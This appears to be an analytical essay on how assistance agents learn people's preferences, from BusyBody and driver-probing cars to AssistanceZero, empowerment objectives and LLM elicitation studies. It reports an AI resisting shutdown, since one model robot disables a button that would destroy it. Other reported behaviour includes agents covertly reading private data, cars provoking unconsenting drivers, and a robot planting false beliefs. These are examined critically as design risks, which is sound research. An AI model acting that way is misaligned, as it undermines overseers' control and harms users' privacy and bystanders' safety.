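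An agent that learns the harm from what people do is likely to make mistakes in this direction. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that people underestimate what language models can infer from their words. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people tell chatbots sensitive things while misunderstanding how the information is used, and accept this as necessary for a useful service. An agent could mistake that resignation for indifference. People also disagree about what is sensitive. When Zhou and colleagues had at least five people compare the privacy of different versions of the same message, agreement was below 80% in more than half the cases.

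Alice can also be harmed without knowing it. Suppose Rob's model counts a harm only if Alice finds out, and there is a 5% chance that she will. The expected harm of reading falls from 5 to 0.25, so reading without asking is worth 7.75, more than the 7.2 for asking, even with no deduction for the question itself. Rob also gains by making discovery less likely. A model that counts the intrusion whether or not she discovers it removes this reason for secrecy. But if she never finds out, she won't complain, and Rob won't learn if it has underestimated how much she minds.

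### Channels without a price

The calculation limits only the kinds of learning it covers. A high penalty on questions led Rob to try out a hotel on Alice, and it can also lead Rob to observe her. Suppose her answer to a question is worth 8 to Rob, and her browsing history, which is slightly less reliable but carries no penalty in Rob's model, is worth 7. Rob asks her when the penalty for a question is 0.5. If the designer raises the penalty to 4, Rob reads her history instead, which interrupts Alice less but reduces her privacy.

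The user's history may be the easier source of information in practice. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the most common current design as an agent that can use everything in a person's connected applications without considering their privacy preferences. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) points out that these applications contain far more than the person would need to share for any one task.

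Weighing the privacy risk of each source separately would not be enough, because an agent can combine harmless facts into a sensitive conclusion. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that language models can infer personal attributes from conversations and activity records. Even if Rob may not ask about Alice's health, it might infer from her calendar and shopping that she is ill.

Krause and Horvitz's measure of identifiability partly handles this, because it is based on what someone could infer from all the facts together. They say the same measure could apply to a sensitive attribute, such as sexual orientation, instead of a person's identity. The designer would still have to list those attributes in advance, and the measure works best if anyone trying to make the inference has only the data in the model.

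### Learning the price by interrupting

An agent that doesn't know how much people mind intrusion has to find out, which can itself be intrusive. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) described a program that learned when its user would mind being interrupted. From time to time it chimed and opened a window asking whether she was busy. Meanwhile it recorded her typing, the titles of her open windows, her calendar, her location and whether it detected conversation. It used these records and her answers to build a model that estimated how much she would mind being interrupted at any moment.

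If a participant was at the computer and ignored the window, the program counted her as busy, so it learned something even when she didn't answer. The four participants found the questions somewhat annoying. But they had agreed to be interrupted and could pause the questions or limit how many they got per hour, so the program wasn't intrusive in the way secretly reading a diary would be.

Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, then made BusyBody count the cost of its own questions, set at \$2 when the user was busy and \$1 when she wasn't. It had to estimate which applied from the model that the questions were meant to improve. They compared four versions over two weeks with 37 people:

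| How BusyBody chose when to ask | Questions per day | Annoyance (1 to 10) | Accuracy after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 7.4 | 66% |
| When unsure of the answer | 19.7 | 6.4 | 63% |
| When the answer was worth the cost | 16.2 | 6.2 | 71% |
| The same, while also setting aside and recalling old answers | 4.7 | 4.9 | 70% |

Weighing the burden of each question reduced the number of questions only modestly, and the difference from random asking could be due to chance. The number fell much further when the program could also set aside answers that no longer fitted the situation and recall them later. That version asked almost all its questions in the first week. Every version also asked roughly two random questions an hour to test its accuracy. Participants couldn't tell these from the other questions, so the annoyance scores include them. Of the 36 people who answered a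 survey afterwards, 24 wanted the questions limited to a training period.

The calculation included a penalty for asking questions but none for recording activity, which BusyBody did continuously in all four versions. An agent that learned in the same way how much Alice values her privacy could avoid asking her most of its questions by watching her more closely.

Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem in their proposal. Their agent has to collect and model a user's privacy preferences to respect them, and those preferences are also sensitive. It might learn them from her permission settings in other applications or, in more advanced systems, from physiological signals. They recommend keeping the model on her device, which limits who else can see it but doesn't reduce how closely the agent observes her.

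## A car that edges towards another driver to learn how they drive

Unlike BusyBody's participants, the drivers that a self-driving car meets have not agreed to be studied, and the car can learn about them by experiment. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that has the car move slightly into another driver's lane, or brake in front of her, to find out whether she is paying attention.

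The car's goal doesn't depend on the other driver's attention, so the car lacks preference uncertainty in the sense of an assistance game. It is closer to the agent that studied Alice to sell her a hotel room. But Sadigh and colleagues also intend their method for learning preferences and goals. They expect that a robot helping someone with a task would deliberately commit to one possible goal and learn from the person's reaction whether it guessed right. An assistant that ordered Alice a slightly wrong lunch to see her reaction would be doing the same thing.

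### How the car estimates attention

The car models the other driver as noisily rational, like the person in the off-switch game, but with her own reward function. Sadigh and colleagues learned a general version of that function from people's driving in a simulator. It covers speed, keeping to the lane and staying clear of other cars. To model a distracted driver, they manually lowered the weight on avoiding collisions. The car's model therefore includes two types of driver, and predicts that the distracted type will react less to the car's actions.

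Write $\phi$ for the driver's type, $x$ for the positions and speeds of both cars, and $u_R$ and $u_H$ for the actions of the robot car and the human. After each of her actions, the car updates its belief $b$ about her type:

$$b_{t+1}(\phi) \propto b_t(\phi)\,P(u_H\mid x,u_R,\phi).$$

Because $u_R$ appears in this formula, the car's action affects how much it learns. Suppose, for illustration, that the car initially estimates a 50% chance that she is attentive. If it stays in its lane, an attentive driver holds her speed 95% of the time and a distracted one 90% of the time, so the car learns almost nothing from watching her (less than 0.01 bits on average). If it edges towards her lane, an attentive driver slows down 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. The car's estimate then rises to 82% if she slows down and falls to 11% if she doesn't, and it gains 0.40 bits of information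 on average.

Sadigh and colleagues gave the car a reward for this gain. At each moment it considers a short sequence of its own actions, predicts how each type of driver would respond, and picks the sequence with the highest total of

$$H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}},$$

where $H$ is again uncertainty, so the first two terms give the information gained. The last term covers ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions, and the designers set its weight $\lambda$ by experiment. The car carries out the start of its plan, observes the driver and plans again.

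Nobody programmed specific manoeuvres. On a highway, the planner nudged into the neighbouring lane when a driver was beside it, and slowed down when she was behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward. A passive version with the same collision-avoidance objective but no reward for information drove straight on in both highway cases and stayed where it was at the intersection.

### Eight drivers in a simulator

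Sadigh and colleagues then tested the planner on eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. Each participant met the active car and the passive car twice, once while paying attention to the road and once while playing a game on a phone. The researchers therefore knew whether the driver was attentive in each of the four conditions, and they recorded the probability the car assigned to the driver being attentive throughout each drive.

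That probability averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones across both versions of the car. The active car gave attentive drivers a higher probability than the passive car did, and distracted drivers a lower one. All the differences between the four conditions were statistically significant ($p<0.0001$). But the tests used estimates from many moments of each drive, so the tiny $p$-values partly reflect repeated readings from the same eight people. The results don't show how well the method would work on older drivers, on a real road, or on drivers distracted by something other than a phone.

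The drivers' behaviour explains the result. Attentive participants kept a larger distance when the active car nudged in or braked, and slowed down when it was at the intersection. Distracted participants did so less. The two groups drove similarly with the passive car.

When the active car learned that the driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed up to let her cross the intersection. But it had to create a small hazard to find this out, and a distracted driver might not handle it.

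These results show that a car can learn more about people by provoking them than by watching them. They don't show that uncertainty makes a car provoke people spontaneously, because the designers added a reward for doing so. The passive car was just as uncertain and didn't provoke the driver. But its planner didn't account for what it would learn later, so its behavior isn't evidence against a spontaneous drive either.

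### Probing without a bonus

Whether a planner without the bonus would probe depends on how it looks ahead. Suppose a car could merge in front of a driver who has a 70% chance of being attentive. Merging is worth 10 if she is attentive, because she makes room, and −30 if she is distracted. Nudging towards her first subtracts 1 and reveals whether she is attentive.

| Plan | She is attentive | She is distracted | Expected value |
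|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind her | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge at once | 10 | −30 | −2 |
| Nudge, then merge only if she is attentive | 9 | −1 | 6 |

A planner that treats its present belief as fixed can't evaluate the last plan, because that plan's final move depends on information the car doesn't yet have. It counts the nudge only as a loss of 1, so it stays behind her. A planner that looks only one move ahead also counts the loss from the nudge but not the benefit. To choose the nudge, a planner has to look ahead as far as the merge and work out what it would do after each possible reaction.

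Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, built a planner that does this. It branches over several possible human responses and updates its belief along each branch. It optimizes only the robot's own trip, with no separate reward for information. Ideally, they write, such a planner would probe people only as far as doing so improves its own expected performance. That ideal can be computed exactly only in the simplest cases, so their planner considers a small sample of futures and stops branching after a few steps.

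They tested it on simulated drivers, with 100 trials for each setting of each planner. In one trial, the car didn't know which lane the other driver preferred. It approached her along the middle of the road, which gave it a better estimate of her preference, and then overtook her safely. The planners that ignored future learning all caused a collision in that trial. In another trial, one of those planners stayed stuck behind a driver who would have made room.

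Hu and Fisac also added Sadigh and colleagues' information bonus to a planner of the same general kind. That version collided rarely too, but its trips were consistently worse by the car's own measure of cost. So a car doesn't need a bonus to probe people, and it does better without one. Hu and Fisac designed their planner to take future learning into account, but the probing came from its ordinary driving task. (Training can produce similar behaviour without any explicit calculation.)

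*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017), an earlier simulation study, suggests that the information is worth having. In freeway lane changes, a planner that knew every driver's hidden traits did significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were alike.

The bonus makes a difference when the car has no use for knowing how the other driver drives. Suppose the car in the table plans to stay in its lane. Without a bonus, it leaves the driver alone, even though a nudge would resolve 0.88 bits of uncertainty. With a bonus of 2 per bit, the car gains 1.76 from the nudge for an effort of 1, so it nudges her.

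### A driver the car does not serve

Alice's dislike of prying gave her some protection from Rob, but the other driver has no such protection. The objective of Sadigh and colleagues' car includes her safety through a collision term, but has no term for startling or annoying her. Suppose the nudge in the table harms her by 8 on average. The car gains 6, so the two lose 2 overall, but the car still nudges her unless its designers gave her harm at least three quarters of the weight they gave the car's own gain.

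Making the car unsure of its passenger's preferences wouldn't solve this. If Alice is the passenger, a car that serves her perfectly gives the other driver's interests only as much weight as she does. It has a reason to learn whether Alice minds frightening people, but no reason to learn whether the other driver minds being frightened, unless Alice or the designers care about that.

In *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning*, Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) almost completely separate the two. Their car learns surrounding drivers' preferences by estimating how they weigh safety, comfort and other goals. It uses these estimates to predict how the drivers will behave, while its own objective consists of its trip, safety and gaining information.

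The driver also can't refuse. Alice could tell Rob to stop asking questions, but a driver on a highway has no time to object and may not realise the car is testing her. In the planner's model, the driver knows the car's next few moves, which a real driver wouldn't. A turn signal is the closest thing to a question, and it works well when the driver is attentive and willing to answer. It is less informative about a distracted driver, who may not see it.

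Human drivers probe each other too. Sadigh and colleagues begin with someone who edges over to see whether another driver will let them in. Gadginmath and colleagues argue that a car can cause congestion and hard braking if it always waits for others to reveal their intentions. A nudge from a car that wants to merge is arguably a request, which other drivers understand and can refuse by holding their position. That defence doesn't cover braking in front of someone only to see how they react.

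A car in traffic also keeps meeting new people. Rob has less reason to study Alice's tastes once it knows them, but the car starts again with every stranger, so a driver surrounded by such cars could face one test after another. Sadigh and colleagues also warn that probing could make a defensive driver more aggressive. Their model leaves this out because it treats a driver's type as fixed.

Later systems do more than observe the reaction. The system in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) probes a simulated driver, then uses what it learns to influence her in ways meant to improve both her experience and the overall result. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends probing from one person to several at once. It gives identifying signs of autism as an example of what robots can learn from behaviour, and many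 people would not want a stranger's machine to do that.

### Limits on probing

Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether people accept being probed, and wrote that exploring safely would be crucial. Most of the later work deals with safety. Gadginmath and colleagues would have preferred to forbid the car from coming too close to others, but this made the planning problem too hard to compute, so they used a penalty instead. A large enough gain can outweigh that penalty.

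*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) sets a stricter limit. The car simulates many possible outcomes, scores how bad each one is, and averages the worst scores, say the worst 5%. The car may probe only if that average stays below a threshold. The paper describes this as keeping the probing within what people will tolerate, but the designers choose the threshold beforehand without asking the drivers.

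Another approach is to limit exploration with a budget. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, object that a weighted bonus can keep rewarding exploration after it has stopped helping. Their system explores only after verifying that the manoeuvre is safe and that the total loss to its mission stays within a fixed amount. They tested it on air resistance and tyre friction, not on people. With people, the budget would still count only the loss to the car's own mission, so it could allow many tests that barely affect that mission but annoy everyone else.

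Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, keep a bonus but prove a limit on its effect. Let $P$ be the variance of the car's estimate of the driver's hidden trait, and let $\rho = P/(1+P)$ be the remaining ambiguity, which lies between 0 and 1. The car minimises $J(U)+\lambda\Psi(U)$, where $J$ is the driving and safety cost of a plan $U$, $\Psi$ is the average ambiguity that the car expects during the plan, and $\lambda$ is now the weight on information. Let $U^*$ be the plan it chooses and $U^0$ the plan it would choose without the bonus. Since $U^*$ has the lower total,

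$$J(U^*)-J(U^0)\;\leq\;\lambda\left[\Psi(U^0)-\Psi(U^*)\right]\;\leq\;\lambda\rho.$$

The last step holds because the model assumes that ambiguity never grows. The paper's version also includes a term for errors in solving the planning problem. With $\lambda=4$, the car accepts an extra cost of at most 2 when the variance is 1, and at most 0.8 when the variance has fallen to 0.25. The car therefore gradually stops probing without a separate rule. But the bonus shrinks because the car has become more certain, not because the information has become useless. The limit on extra cost is highest when the car has just met another driver.

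Their car keeps a larger safety margin while it is uncertain. In 500 simulated merges, it collided in 1.2% of runs, compared with 3.0% for a planner based on Sadigh and colleagues' method. At intersections, the figures were 1.4% and 3.2%. Their car also gained about three times as much information, so the improvement didn't come from probing less. The best alternative planner collided in 1.4% of merges, which is one more collision than their car had in 500 runs.

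A further 2,880 simulated runs compared versions of the car with parts removed:

| Version of the car | Collisions | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its uncertainty | 5.6% | 78.4% | 5.0 s |
| Keeps a fixed safety margin | 0.5% | 86.7% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, but doesn't adapt its margin | 2.1% | 88.2% | 6.2 s |
| Probes and adapts its margin | 0.9% | 92.9% | 5.6 s |

The full system succeeded most often, but the car with a fixed margin had the fewest collisions. Compared with that car, the full system saved 2.3 seconds per run but collided in an extra 0.4% of runs. The time saved benefits the car's passenger, but the other driver shares the collision risk.

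The other drivers in these tests were simulated, so the tests could not show whether the car's behaviour would annoy people. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out that researchers rarely evaluate such systems from the other driver's point of view. They propose measuring how safe that driver feels, how aggressive and predictable the car seems, and how much effort it takes to deal with it. Designers could use these measurements to give the driver's discomfort a weight in the car's objective, or to rule out manoeuvres that most drivers find unacceptable.

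## Assistants trained to help with a goal they are not told

Hu and Fisac's car probed other drivers without a bonus for information, but its designers had built the planner to work out what each reaction would reveal. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, and nobody programs them to look for evidence. Researchers have used small games to test whether these agents learn to seek information about people anyway.

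### A helper that follows the person around

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together to play a game on a grid of 25 squares. One network, the principal, stands in for a human user, and the other is its assistant. The grid holds ten objects of two kinds, and only the principal knows which kind to collect. Both players gain 1 for each object of the right kind and lose 1 for each object of the wrong kind. A game lasts ten moves, and the assistant gets no reward signal until the game ends, so it can learn the goal only from the principal's behaviour.

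This assistant has only a memory, which it must learn to use during training. Unlike the block-building robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, it has no built-in probabilities to update.

If both kinds are equally likely to be the right one, an object collected without knowing which is right is worth 0 on average, so the assistant can help only by learning what the principal wants. In the first experiment, both players could see the whole grid, so the assistant only had to watch. The pair scored 4.6, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to play alone. An assistant without a memory moved around but never collected anything.

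In Experiment 2, each player could see only the squares next to it, and all the objects lay around the edge, so the assistant could no longer see what the principal was doing unless it stayed close. It learned to move with the principal until the principal's actions revealed the goal, and then it went off to collect objects by itself. The joint reward averaged 4.7 ± 0.2, with 2.8 ± 0.2 from the principal's objects and 1.9 ± 0.1 from the assistant's.

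So information seeking can appear when the reward counts only objects. The result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the two networks had trained together and the assistant was partly following a routine learned during that training. Woodward and colleagues noticed that a pair tended to set off in the same direction every game, and that the direction differed between training runs.

Being followed has no downside for the principal on a grid. But Alice might well object if an assistant used the same strategy and followed her from room to room until it could tell what she wanted.

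In Experiment 3 the assistant learned to ask the principal whether to collect an object. Each game had one object in a small L-shaped corridor, and every move by the principal reduced the pair's reward by 0.1. In half the games the assistant could see which kind of object to collect, so the principal didn't know whether the assistant needed help. When the assistant was unsure, it asked by moving into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

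The assistant's objects earned 0.5 per game, the most possible if the object is the right kind half the time. The principal's share was −0.1, the penalty for its moves. If the principal moved only when asked, each answer incurred a penalty of about 0.2 and was worth 0.5. The penalty was in effect a penalty on asking, and the assistant learned to ask a question whose answer was worth more than that. Woodward and colleagues didn't vary the penalty in this experiment, so we don't know whether the assistant would have stopped asking at a higher one.

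Ten people took the principal's place in a version with images. They scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of games the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout, apparently because it had learned to interpret another network's behavior rather than a person's.

### Building a house from a plan the assistant can't see

Those games had only two possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for the block-building video game Minecraft. The player sees the plan of a house as a transparent overlay, but the assistant doesn't. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns the player and the assistant one point each, and each incorrect one loses them a point each.

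A standard trial-and-error method failed at this. Because the assistant was uncertain about the goal, most of its early blocks were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing rather than to seek more information. Even in the best variant, the assistant built only 7% of the house. That variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

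Their solution was to separate predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location, and also what the person will do next. The assistant then simulates possible sequences of its own moves and the person's replies. It estimates the reward at each step as

$$\hat{R} = \sum_\theta R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)\;\hat{p}(\theta\mid h'),$$

where $s$ is the current state of the site, $a_H$ and $a_R$ are the person's and the assistant's moves, $\theta$ is a possible house, and $h'$ is the history including those simulated moves. Because the prediction changes within the simulation, this planner, like Hu and Fisac's, can value information without a bonus for it.

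The assistant built 27% of the house in the test where the standard method built 7%. Switching off the simulation after training made no difference, so the network had learned what the planner computed.

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions. On a five-point scale, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 ± 0.5 for an expert human. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than when building alone.

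This assistant mainly watches. For example, it waits for the player to outline the foundation and then digs out the rest. It can't ask questions, because it can only move, place or break blocks, and wait. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that an assistant trained the same way on conversations would ask clarifying questions.

In this setting, the assistant can learn a lot with little effort by watching. It sees the whole site from wherever it stands, including who last changed each block, so it doesn't have to follow anyone. The player has to build anyway, and her building reveals the plan. Houses are also regular enough that a few blocks are good evidence about many others. The assistant therefore has little to gain from more active ways of learning.

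The assistant also loses almost nothing by experimenting. Placing a wrong block lowers the reward by 1 and removing it raises the reward by 1, so the pair lose only time on a bad guess that someone later undoes. The reward does not separately count the player's effort in correcting it. In one game the assistant built the walls a block too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. A deliberate test of the player's wishes would look the same, but a mistake is the simpler explanation. Laidlaw and colleagues report no test of whether the assistant ever places a block to see how the player reacts.

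### Few opportunities to intrude

None of these assistants spied on anyone or lied, but they had hardly any opportunity to. Other recent work has the same limitation. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper has to watch someone continuously and guess which two blocks she wants to join, early enough to be useful but not so early that it helps with the wrong goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the assistant acts only in response to what the person has just done, so it cannot probe her within a round.

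Woodward and colleagues also trained an assistant that could see which kind of object to collect. With the whole grid visible, that assistant and its principal scored 4.9, compared with 4.6 for the pair whose assistant had to learn this by watching. When the principal's moves carried a penalty, the scores were 4.0 and 3.6. An action that let the assistant read the principal's private instructions would therefore add an estimated 0.3 or 0.4 per game at most, and the reward includes no penalty for taking it.

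The gain would probably be much larger in Minecraft. The standard training method easily produced agents that could build a house when they could see its plan, and the plan was on the player's screen the whole time. If Laidlaw and colleagues had added an action that copied the plan to the assistant, an assistant trained on this reward would presumably have learned to use that action, whether or not the player minded. They surveyed people about whether the assistant was helpful, predictable and too active, but not about how they felt about being watched.

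A better test would give the assistant several ways to learn the person's goal, including some the person would object to, and vary the penalty for using each one. Until someone runs such a test, the good behaviour of these assistants is very weak evidence that preference uncertainty is safe. The evidence that training can produce information seeking is stronger, because these assistants did seek information.

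### Help that doesn't depend on the goal

Another approach avoids the question of what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens. Formally,

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A)} I(A;S_T\mid s),$$

where $A$ is a sequence of her actions, $S_T$ is the situation at the end of it, and $I$ is how many bits her actions reveal about that situation. If every action has a certain result, this is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations she can bring about. Opening a door that raises the number from four to eight adds one bit.

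An assistant that maximises only empowerment gains nothing from learning Alice's preferences, because they don't appear in its objective. It has no reason to ask her what she likes or to read her diary to find out.

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person who was trying to reach a particular square. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. These are the results when the person started in the centre:

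| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring assistant failed when it put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to the block until time ran out, which gave the assistant no new information. A single question would have solved the problem, but the assistant had no way to ask one. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment avoided this failure, but the person needed nearly twice as many steps as with an assistant that had the right candidate goals.

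In a study with 20 people, Du and colleagues applied the idea to a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft. With a copilot that could override their controls, players landed successfully 33% of the time if the copilot's reward included an approximation of empowerment, and 17% if it didn't. When the reward put too much weight on empowerment, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing at all, because landing ends the player's control over where the craft goes.

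The same conflict arises outside games. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer holiday choices, and that an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children for that reason. They also prove that high empowerment over a long horizon guarantees a person a minimum average reward, but the proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen.

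Assistants can also harm people other than the user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to empower one user in a grid that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated grids. An assistant trained this way might keep reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving her colleagues with nowhere to meet.

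### Other reasons to watch

An assistant that ignores a person's preferences can still use information about her. In one of Du and colleagues' illustrations, a robot controls several doors and leaves one shut because the person wouldn't fit through it. To work that out, it has to know her size. Their copilot was rewarded for landing at the right site but couldn't see where that was. It kept a record of the player's last 20 inputs, which could help it guess.

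Myers and colleagues measure the influence a person has through her actual behavior, so their assistant needs to see her actions. With a simulated cook in one kitchen of the video game Overcooked, the assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward and 69 for one that acted at random. They note that an agent able to restrict its own observations might exploit the measure, which could give it a reason to see less.

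Some versions need little or no personal data. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to complete only the text that a language model found predictable, and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. It was trained on solutions that another model had written to public programming problems. In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to one that simply wrote short completions, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. When it is uncertain, it stops writing and doesn't ask the user questions. But an assistant that had read everything Alice had written before could predict more of her code, so a designer who wanted longer completions would have a reason to collect her past writing.

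Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe a robot that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It relies on a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal, and they expect general statistics to supply most of what it needs. They measure a person's power as

$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^2,$$

where $C_g$ is her chance of achieving goal $g$ if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. (The exponent 2 is their suggested choice.) Someone who can achieve any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits.

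This robot would still benefit from knowing how often Alice makes mistakes. Suppose it has to decide how many options to offer her, and she is $w$ times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular one of the others. With $k$ options, she gets what she wants with probability $w/(w+k-1)$. Her power is greatest when $k=w-1$, because a longer menu leads to too many errors. If $w$ is 5, the robot should offer four options, and if $w$ is 17, it should offer 16. If it thinks these two values are equally likely and maximises her average power, it should offer eight, and learning the true value of $w$ would add about 0.17 bits on average. So although the robot has no use for knowing which option Alice wants, it would benefit from a record of her mistakes, which she may consider just as private.

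Heitzig and Potham calculate that if people give the wrong command 10% of the time and delay matters only slightly, the robot should still ask for one confirmation before it obeys. It asks because a mistaken command would keep the person from reaching her goal, whatever that is. Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if this helped them coordinate, which would require it to learn what those people believe.

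The robot also has a reason to preserve itself. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot usually lets people pause it, but in most cases it disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. Removing preference uncertainty removes the agent's interest in preferences, but an agent that considers itself useful can still resist permanent shutdown.

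Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, as do Heitzig and Potham. In Heitzig and Potham's version, the robot would weight each goal in the sum by the probability that the person has it. This should make the help faster and more specific. It would also make information about her preferences valuable to the robot again, and that value would be greater the further the weights could move from treating all goals alike.

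## Language-model assistants: asking, guessing and reading personal data

Most assistants today are language models, and few of them work like the agents above. Developers train a language model on a great deal of text, then on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. The model has no explicit list of things Alice might want with a probability for each, and it doesn't calculate what an answer from her would be worth. Its training mostly determines whether it asks her, guesses or looks something up, though its instructions and tools can change this.

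Developers can tell a model to report how unsure it is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that specifies which kinds of uncertainty the agent should report at each step, as numbers between 0 and 1. The agent generates these numbers together with its reasoning and its next action. Rob's uncertainty determined his actions, but nothing guarantees that this agent's actions are consistent with the numbers it reports. Results about Rob therefore don't carry over directly to these systems, and we have to examine how the systems behave.

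### Interviews by a language model

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 interview people and then predict their decisions, a method they call generative active task elicitation. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three topics: which news articles they would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a well-formed email address. Depending on the group, the model asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge. Other participants described their preferences in writing instead, and for the news topic some labelled real articles. Everyone had up to five minutes.

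An interview can bring up things that people wouldn't think to write down. In the paper's example, a reader says they are interested in science and dislike finance, but mentions playing tennis and reading a lot about it only when asked about hobbies.

Li and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to each person's actual answers, and how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes. Open-ended questions did better than written descriptions on the news and email address tasks, and about as well on the stolen bread task. People generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing, and often less. The interviews don't seem to have steered people much, since those who were interviewed and those who wrote descriptions gave similar answers to the test questions.

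Li and colleagues define an objective that weighs a person's effort against how badly the model's predictions fit her decisions, which is close to the trade-off Rob makes when each question carries a penalty. But their system doesn't optimise this objective. They told GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, and the interview ended when time ran out. So the experiment shows that a language model can ask useful questions, but it doesn't test whether the model would stop asking at the right point. Li and colleagues also warn that a little information about someone can be enough to predict many other personal characteristics.

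Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added the missing probabilities. In their system, GPT-4 first names ten features that might matter to a news reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A separate program keeps a set of imaginary readers who weigh these features differently. It chooses from 990 possible questions, each comparing two kinds of article described by two features apiece. Like Bıyık and colleagues' robot, it picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, here about how the reader weighs the features. GPT-4 puts the comparison into plain English with two sample articles. After the reader answers, the program gives more weight to the imaginary readers who would probably have answered the same way.

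About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes, then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. The full system learned their tastes best. From the same answers to the program's questions, the program made better predictions than GPT-4. The program also made better predictions from its own comparisons than from ones GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 made much better predictions from its own open-ended questions than from comparisons, but still did worse than the full system. One person complained that the chatbot interviewing them behaved "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another that it kept asking the same question.

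GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may keep better track of what people tell them. Still, the experiment suggests that explicit uncertainty makes an assistant better at learning about people, which gives developers a practical reason to add it. Handa and colleagues' rule rewards any reduction in uncertainty, like the rule that led Rob to ask about Alice's politics before booking her hotel. Their assistant couldn't stray far from the task because it had only ten features to ask about and five minutes to ask.

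### What people write and what they choose

An assistant can also learn from what people have chosen before. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared past choices with written instructions as guides for an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each of 267 people chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for the agent to make similar choices for them. They had a reason to write good instructions, because the agent's choices could determine their bonus. They then made 13 new choices, which the agent had to predict.

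| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| Two suitable earlier choices | about 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the earlier choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Past choices did better mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote averaged 1,546 and worked almost as well as the choices. But the advantage of past choices was small. They were the better guide for 46% of people, instructions were better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest.

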